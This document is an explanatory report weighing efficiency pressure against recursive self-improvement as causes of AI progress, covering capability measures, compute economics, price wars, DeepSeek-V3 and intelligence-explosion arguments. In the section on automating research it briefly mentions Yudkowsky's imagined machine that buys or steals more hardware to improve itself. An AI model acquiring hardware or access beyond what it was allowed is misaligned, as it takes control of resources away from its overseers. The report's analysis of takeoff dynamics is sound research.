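# Efficiency pressure and recursive self-improvement as explanations of AI progress

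## What is being explained, and the two explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained ability very quickly since about 2019, and two explanations are common. The first is efficiency pressure. Computing power, money and data are scarce and AI companies compete with one another, so they look for ways to get more ability from each unit of these resources. The second is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Some people expect this loop to make progress faster and faster, while others think the loop is real but limited.

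### How researchers measure ability

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) measure progress poorly over long periods. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later models score near 100% on an easy one, so the scores don't show how much the models differ in ability. Researchers have built two measures that avoid this problem.

The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one that takes a person three seconds, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In another, of about an hour, it writes a program to convert data from one format to another, and the eight-hour tasks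 include making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h. This h is the model's time horizon. The measured time horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were quickly getting better at the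 skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

An eight-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. The model itself usually takes less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents (models that can use tools and act on a computer) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in eight hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while work inside a company is messier. The people who set the times also had little background in the tasks, much like a new hire. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours and 35%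 of those of four to eight hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours at most on that work. Succeeding half the time is also a low bar, and in the 2025 data the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI, a research institute, builds it from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which gives each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The researchers found the numbers that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI sets it so that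 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model does. Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than expected from their overall score. Companies can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index.

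A more basic difficulty with both measures is that whether progress appears to be speeding up depends partly on the scale used. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

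### Compute, software and effective compute

"Compute" means the amount of calculation that computers carry out. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a model, experimental compute into testing research ideas on models that the company will never release, and inference compute into running a trained model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an AI researcher. Final training runs can be a small part of a company's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%.

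Ability also grows when companies use the same compute better. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or data. For example, a new model design or the removal of poor training text can reduce the compute needed. Many people call this "algorithmic progress", but Ho thinks the name is misleading because much of the gain may come from data. Most estimates put the rate of progress at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

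Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times as much compute as last year's, and better software means that any given level of ability now takes a third of the compute. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. With last year's software, the company would have needed 12 times last year's compute to build the same model.

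On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 56% of the twelvefold gain and software about 44%. Compute grew fourfold and software efficiency threefold. Because these factors multiply, we can compare their contributions by counting doublings. Fourfold growth is 2 doublings, threefold growth is about 1.58, and twelvefold growth is their sum, about 3.58, so compute's share is 2/3.58. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). At that rate, a year of twelvefold growth adds some 16 points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8.

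The 56/44 split is an accounting calculation that assumes the software would have been 3 times better whatever the size of the training run. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If the threefold gain included some of those, part of software's 44% appeared only because the company had bought more chips. The split also doesn't show who found the improvements, since software's share would be 44% whether people or AI agents had found them.

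### Motive and mechanism

According to the efficiency-pressure explanation, AI improves for the same sort of reason that engines and solar panels did. A company whose software is three times as efficient can train the same model for a third of the money, or a better model for the same money. Its rivals know this, so companies put talented people and large budgets into finding savings. This explanation doesn't require AI to do any of the research. If it is sufficient by itself, more chips, staff and money should speed up progress, and a shortage of any of them should slow it down.

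On the self-improvement account, AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Better models write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so each generation speeds up the development of the next. A company with enough chips can start another thousand copies of a model much faster than it can double its skilled staff. If this account is right and the effect is strong enough, progress should at some point grow faster than staff, chips and money.

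The two explanations mostly answer different questions, so they are not straightforward rivals. Efficiency pressure explains why so much effort goes into getting more from less, while self-improvement is a claim about who or what does that work. Anyone who expects runaway progress also claims that the results feed back strongly enough to make progress accelerate.

A company might use an AI agent to rewrite the low-level code that runs its chips, so that training costs less. The company's motive would be to save money, as the efficiency-pressure account says. An AI would have done the research, but the saving might not lead to further and faster savings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the old code already got 50% of what the chips could deliver, no rewrite can more than double the chips' output.

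So evidence of a strong incentive to economise doesn't count against self-improvement, and AI doing a lot of research isn't evidence enough that a runaway is coming. The incentive can still affect which improvements research produces. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found improvements that pay off mainly in large training runs because their own runs were getting larger. Developers had little reason to look for methods that needed more chips than anyone owned.

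### From a feedback loop to an explosion

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different things. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. OpenAI uses it for AI accelerating the development of future AI, and has a separate term, "full RSI", for something it does not announce as a goal. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic in 2026, reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. So two people could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether RSI has begun there. The broad sense, in which AI contributes to better AI that then contributes more, is the more useful starting point, provided that the stronger claims have their own names. Cunningham and colleagues give four definitions, and it helps to note what each one leaves open.

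| Term | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today goes back into it as an input tomorrow | Whether AI does any research, and whether progress is speeding up or slowing down |
| Automatable research | AI working alone can make improvements at least as good as human researchers make, at the same cost | Whether companies actually hand the work over, and whether progress speeds up if they do |
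| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make progress speed up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs | How long the speed-up lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capability goes to infinity in finite time | Whether anything like it could happen outside a model |

Many writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than this. Ho, for instance, discusses a "software intelligence explosion", in which automated researchers improve AI software, which yields smarter or more numerous researchers, and so on. This acceleration sustains itself through software alone and does not require any quantity to become infinite. "Mathematical singularity" is a clearer name for the strict version, in which a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a definite date.

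A feedback loop is by far the weakest of the four. Engineers design computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Faster chips run the design and simulation software faster, which helps the engineers produce still faster chips. This loop has run for decades without causing runaway improvement. The strength of the loop's response matters, and economists measure it with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Here the input is the level of the technology, and the output is the amount of improvement that a fixed research staff adds in a year.

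If the elasticity is one half, making the technology 4 times better doubles its yearly improvement. Because the base is now 4 times as large, the percentage growth rate halves, even though the technology is still helping to improve itself. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. With an elasticity of 1.5, a fourfold better technology yields 8 times the yearly improvement, so the growth rate doubles, and growth keeps accelerating as long as the elasticity stays above 1. Drawing on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity for semiconductors well below 1. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept putting more research effort into them.

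AI has a source of feedback that chips lack, because better software makes more capable models, which then do research on software. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this feedback to the ordinary effect of past discoveries on new ones, and in their model acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1. Automating all of the research would therefore not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since ideas may get harder to find, or compute or data may run short. The mathematician I. J. Good was more confident, arguing in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The total could also exceed 1 while people still do some of the research.

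As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues thought the total was probably still too low for acceleration to sustain itself. By their rough calibration, it would do so if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by 15%, and they put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9%. The companies have better evidence, but little of it is public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published that November, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

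## The case that scarce resources drive the gains

The efficiency-pressure explanation requires only that companies compete and that they want more compute than they can afford.

### Why saving compute pays

Suppose a company has B dollars for a training run and a unit of compute costs p dollars, so it can buy B/p units. If its software is A times as efficient as last year's, then:

effective compute = A × B/p

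Halving the compute needed for a result does as much for a model as doubling the training budget. That saving is therefore worth another $100 million to a company with a $100 million budget, and another $1 billion to a company with a $1 billion budget. The reward for finding savings grows with the compute bill, even though the research may be no harder. As training budgets rise, it becomes worth paying more people to look for smaller savings.

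A company can use a better method in every later run, whereas it can spend extra money only once. However, its rivals can use the method too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that if a breakthrough is easy to replicate, other companies soon catch up, and the company that made it needs another one to stay ahead.

The same reasoning applies to running models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that demand for the company's models was growing faster than its capacity, so its main aim was to serve more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from the same hardware. When customers want more than a company's chips can produce, 10% more output per chip means about 10% more to sell. OpenAI spread requests more evenly across its machines and cut the cost of serving the model by 20% by improving kernels, the low-level programs that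 run on the chips. Token generation became over 15% more efficient through improvements to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. GPT-5.6 did much of this work itself, but OpenAI pursued it because compute was scarce.

Competition pressures even reluctant companies to improve. Suppose two companies sell equally good models for $10 per million tokens, and each has costs of $8. One cuts its costs to $4 and lowers its price to $6. The other loses $2 on every million tokens if it matches that price and loses its customers if it doesn't, so it has to find a similar saving or offer something better.

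Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. Businesses had begun sending routine work to cheap models, many of them Chinese, and saving the expensive American ones for hard tasks. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a startup that moved 90% of its workload off Anthropic's and Google's models. On one developer platform, the Chinese company DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April to 17% in May. OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too.

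At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Anthropic offered its new Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model, as Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). In August, OpenAI temporarily cut the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 20% for input and a third for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

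Efficiency probably doesn't explain all of the 80% price cut. OpenAI presents the cut as passing on its efficiency gains in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). But the two gains it quantifies, 20% and 15%, would together lower costs by only about 30%, since 0.8/1.15 is roughly 0.7. Load balancing and earlier work, for which OpenAI gives no figures, may account for more. Max Woolf notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) that without the cut, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost. Some of the reduction may therefore have come out of OpenAI's profit margin.

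### Induced innovation

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A country short of farm workers would tend to invent machinery, and one short of land would tend to invent better seeds and fertiliser. On this view, AI companies look for ways to save compute because they are short of it.

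W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that companies want to lower their total costs and don't care which input they save. A dollar saved on compute is worth no more than a dollar saved on salaries. The usual answer is that an input's share of total costs affects how much a company can save by using less of it. If compute makes up two-thirds of a company's costs, a 10% saving on compute lowers the total by 6.7%, while a 10% saving on everything else lowers it by 3.3%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, so most of the potential savings were in other costs.

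Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) complicates the theory by identifying two incentives that can conflict. The first, the price effect, is close to Hicks's idea. Goods made with a scarce input sell for more, so making that input more productive is more profitable. The second, the market-size effect, favours the plentiful input, because an invention that works with it has more uses. In Acemoglu's model, the price effect outweighs the market-size effect only when the inputs are hard to substitute for each other.

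A shortage of chips doesn't guarantee that researchers will concentrate on saving them. Whether they do depends on how well a company can replace compute with researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure this as inconclusive. If the price effect is stronger, the labs with the fewest chips should make the largest gains in efficiency. If the market-size effect is stronger, labs with many chips should find methods that use many chips.

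### How fast prices have fallen

If companies are under pressure to economise, the price of a fixed level of ability should fall quickly, and it has. In March 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the cheapest models that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 scored 33% on those questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million. For other scores and benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were all recent, so Cottier and colleagues were unsure whether they would last.

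Prices per token overstate the gain, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning and use many more tokens on each question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(price) = a + b × log(s/(1 − s)) + c × t

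Here s is the model's score and t is time in years, so c measures how prices changed for models with the same score. If c is −1.67, for example, the same score costs e^(−1.67), or 0.19, times as much a year later, a 5.3-fold fall. The researchers focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Prices for these fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues then separated the causes. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fell faster for models overall than for open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. The researchers also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year, and attributed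 the rest to software. The first row of this table is the product of the last three.

| Yearly fall in price | PhD-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From better software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

Software accounted for about 70% of the fall in price for the science questions and about half for mathematics, counted in doublings. Competition could explain more than a third of the fall for mathematics, so falling prices are a poor guide to efficiency unless we can separate out profit margins. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that companies' prices for running the same model often varied tenfold, and estimated that many proprietary models sold at a substantial mark-up.

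The software estimate is also uncertain. For science questions, its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and the gain disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only those with the lowest prices for their performance. They suggest that developers of the other models were prioritizing other goals, such as speed. Even so, the threefold figure describes the cheapest good models at each date, and typical models may have improved much less.

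The fall in the price of using models is also different from software progress in training. A company can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run. The price then falls, even if training took more compute. So the price data show strong pressure to make models cheap to run, but they don't measure how much of the growth in ability came from more efficient training.

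### DeepSeek-V3 and the chip export controls

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that had to economise. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers. A year later the government barred that too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. These chips calculated quickly but exchanged data slowly, which matters when thousands of them train one model together.

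DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company got around this. V3 is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are divided among many small networks called experts, and the model uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves a lot of computation, but some experts can get too many tokens while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty in training to even out the load, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that affects how often the model chooses it. After each training step, the score goes down if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underused.

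Two other techniques save memory. A language model normally stores data about each token it has read, to use when producing later tokens. V3 compresses this data. It also does many of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the 16-bit numbers that were standard and let the chips calculate faster. DeepSeek dealt with the slow connections by writing a training schedule called DualPipe, which keeps the chips calculating while data travels between them. The company reports that this avoided nearly all of the delay.

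A later paper on the model's design, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), says the company fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware. Hicks would have predicted this, though it is hard to know how much of it the export controls caused. DualPipe clearly suits a chip with slow connections, but mixtures of experts and low-precision arithmetic save money for everyone, and other developers had already used both.

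V3 became famous for its low training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its report that this leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of developing the DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning the company used to train V3. Final training runs made up 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they are a small part of research compute at Chinese companies too. If DeepSeek's share was also 10%, its research compute would have cost about $56 million.

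V3 was cheap, but prices were falling across the AI industry, and V3's was roughly on the existing trend. In Epoch AI's data, V3 cost 48 cents per million tokens, compared with 41 cents on the trend for models that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions and 43 cents on the trend for models that matched GPT-4o on a ranking based on users' preferences. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI fitted each trend to only a handful of models, including V3. The comparison with Google, which was under no export controls, is more informative. In February 2025, six weeks after V3, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 18 cents and scored higher than V3 on both the science questions and the user ranking.

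In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that training costs normally fell about fourfold a year. Since DeepSeek's V3 came out later and was somewhat weaker, he thought a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. If Sonnet cost $40 million, the trend would put V3 at $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. Amodei had reasons to play down a rival and was arguing for tighter export controls, but the price data also support his conclusion. DeepSeek seems to have kept up with the trend using worse chips, which is impressive, but there's little sign that scarcity pushed it ahead of the trend.

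### Do the labs with the fewest chips lead?

The companies with the least compute are not ahead, as they should be if scarcity were the main cause of progress. In June 2026 Semafor's *AI price war begins* put the leading American labs months ahead of open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek. In Gundlach and colleagues' data from November 2025, the highest scores on science questions came mostly from closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

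This rules out the simplest version of the argument, but induced innovation predicts that constrained labs will use compute more efficiently, which they can do while still being behind. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example. The leader then has about 3.5 times as much effective compute as a lab six months behind (roughly the square root of 12). If the leader also has 10 times as much physical compute, the trailing lab's software must be almost 3 times as efficient as the leader's.

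The better comparison is therefore between the costs of models that perform equally well. Open-weight models do well on this measure. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, they made up most of the best choices at low and medium cost. For August 2026, Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* reported tests that compared the cost of a whole task, which is fairer than comparing prices per token because a model with a higher price per token may need fewer attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash but cost nearly twice as much. Claude Opus 5 on a medium setting roughly matched Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on both results and cost.

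So the constrained labs have at most a modest lead in efficiency, and even that is uncertain. Prices include profit margins, which are probably larger for closed models, so the American companies' costs may be lower than these comparisons suggest. American companies with plenty of compute also publish some open-weight models, so "open-weight" is an imperfect stand-in for "short of chips". Companies that are behind can also learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' output, which is cheaper than discovering everything themselves.

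Scarcity may also slow research down, because testing whether a new method works takes a lot of compute. A lab with few chips has more to gain from each saving relative to its needs, but it can run fewer experiments to find one. A lab with many chips also saves more money with each percentage point, because its bills are larger. The efficiency-pressure explanation is therefore most convincing when it includes the resources to experiment as well as the shortage. American labs have less compute than they need to meet customer demand, but far more to experiment with than labs with few chips.

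### Why savings don't end the shortage

Efficiency pressure can persist as AI gets cheaper, because lower prices attract more use. A company that needs half as much compute for each task could buy fewer chips, but the extra use can outweigh that saving. William Stanley Jevons described this rebound effect in *The Coal Question* (1865), arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

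Whether total spending rises depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If this elasticity, ε, is constant, halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε and spending by 2^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, people use 1.4 times as much AI and spend about 30% less. If it is 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend about 40% more. When the lower price comes entirely from better software, compute use changes by the same factor as spending, so more efficient software increases the demand for chips if ε is above 1.

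AI spending seems to have followed this pattern. While the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold. The best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as many, the cost of the best results rises tenfold.

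The extra spending also bought users greater ability. Among models that were good value at the time, ability on science questions improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost as it did without that limit. The difference was much smaller for coding and mathematics. Cheaper tokens can therefore lead to greater ability, because users can afford longer reasoning.

These figures don't measure the rebound itself, because models also became more capable, which would have increased demand even at the old prices. Spending can also fall in the short run, when customers pay less for the same work. In June 2026 an index of AI spending fell, and Hindustan Times reported a hedge fund's view that the switch to cheaper models was partly responsible.

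If the rebound is strong over the longer run, it creates a feedback loop in which each saving makes new uses worthwhile, these uses fill the available chips, and companies have to look for further savings. OpenAI seems to expect this, since it said when announcing its price cuts that meeting demand would take both more compute and more productive compute. The loop can continue even if people do all of the research.

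### Why labs found methods that suit large training runs

A different group of experiments, by Gundlach and others in 2025, found that many of the most important software improvements had been scale-dependent. This matters for any forecast of what would happen if the supply of compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two equations for capability, C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

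C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first equation, but in the second, which is deliberately extreme, they help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000.

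Researchers usually estimate software progress by dividing capability by compute. In this example the result would go from 100 to 200, so software would seem to have become twice as efficient that year, though the company had invented nothing and only bought more chips. If AI progress really works this way, researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress, however clever they were.

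That conclusion may be too pessimistic if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, labs found such methods only because their own runs were growing. They call this directed technical change. A lab that expects to have 10 times as many chips in two years wants algorithms that will work well on them, and it couldn't test algorithms that need a million times as many. This is close to Acemoglu's market-size effect, since labs look for methods that use the input that is becoming plentiful.

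If that is right, the bias towards large scale could change when incentives do. A lab that couldn't get more chips would look for ways to do more with small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Software progress might then continue with fixed compute, whether people or AI systems did the research. But labs may also have found methods that work best at large scale because those are the ones that exist. DeepSeek's work shows that a company can direct its research towards the hardware it has, but that work still involved training a very large model, so it is little evidence of how much there is to find at small scale.

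The theory of induced innovation is also hard to use against self-improvement, because it implies that efficiency pressure gives companies a reason to build the self-improvement loop over the longer run. Cunningham and colleagues note that the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. By Hicks's reasoning, companies should then look for inventions that save on researchers, such as AI that can do research. This incentive could weaken when compute is especially scarce. By June 2026, for instance, access to computing cost far more than OpenAI had paid for it during the previous year.

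Making AI researchers cheaper might not be enough to keep that loop going. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes between getting more work out of each unit of compute and being able to do new kinds of work. A company that halves the cost of running a model can afford twice as many copies, but none of them can do a task the original couldn't. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. In his model, efficiency gains alone speed up research for a while, until the tasks AI still can't do limit further progress.

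## The case that AI improving AI will drive the gains

The idea that AI could drive its own progress is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, proposed it in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur".

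### Good's argument

Good gave the best-known version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

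One better machine isn't an explosion, so Good was taking for granted that the process repeats. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Designing AI is intellectual work.
2. AI will learn to do this work as well as people do.
3. Better AI will do the work better, or companies will be able to run more copies of it.
4. Each improvement will therefore enlarge the research workforce, which will make the next improvement sooner.
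5. No limit will stop this soon.

Few people dispute that designing AI is intellectual work. Good assumed a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual task, so he didn't need to show that AI would learn to design AI. The weak point is the claim that each improvement brings the next one sooner. A better machine may be a better designer but still take longer to find the next improvement, because the easy ones have already been found.

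### Yudkowsky and the chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI did more than anyone to develop Good's idea. In a 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or take off once it is used to improve itself. He thought it extremely unlikely to advance at close to a human pace.

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, as an illustration. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the chain reaction can't sustain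 itself, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's team raised k to only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

For AI, Yudkowsky called the case where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". A fizzle could happen even if every machine designs a better one. If the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and the percentage gain then halves with each generation to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first.

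Yudkowsky expected the returns to be high. He argued that people invented agriculture, science and computers with much the same brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve the software it thinks with. He also noted that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve as it rises, though Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was very oversimplified. Both points suggest that AI's feedback could be stronger than anything in human history, but we can't infer from them whether k would be above 1.

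### Automating a company's research

Yudkowsky imagined a single machine that rewrites its own software, or that buys or steals more hardware. The argument no longer depends on such a machine, because AI companies already train one model after another, and each model can do some of the research for the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord counts this as recursive self-improvement even when people still do almost all of the work.

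Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave the argument its modern form. They asked what would happen if AI could do all of a company's AI research and development but the company got no more hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make much the same case. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so leading researchers clearly take the idea seriously. But Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their argument.

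Better AI in effect gives a company a larger research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that if research were fully automated, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply that staff by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

They also give reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and can often measure whether a change has helped. AI companies have detailed data on how their own staff work, and the first to automate its research would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

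### Why software would come first

AI could also speed up AI progress by improving chips. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares three feedback loops and the delays in each.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better algorithms, data and ways of using models | About three months to train a leading model, and less for later adjustments |
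| Chip technology | Design better chips | Many months to bring a new design into factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production | Build more chips, with the help of robots | Years to build a new factory |

A company can run better software on the chips it already has, so an improved model can start work on its successor as soon as it is ready. A better chip design doesn't help research until a factory has made the chips. Software research is also less varied than chip industry work, involves no physical work, and has more online data for AI to learn from. The researchers therefore expect AI to take over software research more suddenly.

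They also expect the first jump in speed to be larger. The estimates they cite for automated software research range from 2 to 20 times the earlier pace, though they call these very speculative. For chips, they draw on interviews about an AI that designs chips 100 times as fast as people do. The answers imply that hardware progress would be 2 to 4 times as fast over the next year.

The loops could also reinforce one another. If software research produced much more capable AI, that AI could quickly take over chip design and shorten some of the delays in the table. Eth and Davidson assume that a company gets no more hardware, which is cautious because in practice it would probably keep buying chips.

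### How one company could run millions of researchers

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training finishes, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years because training runs were growing.

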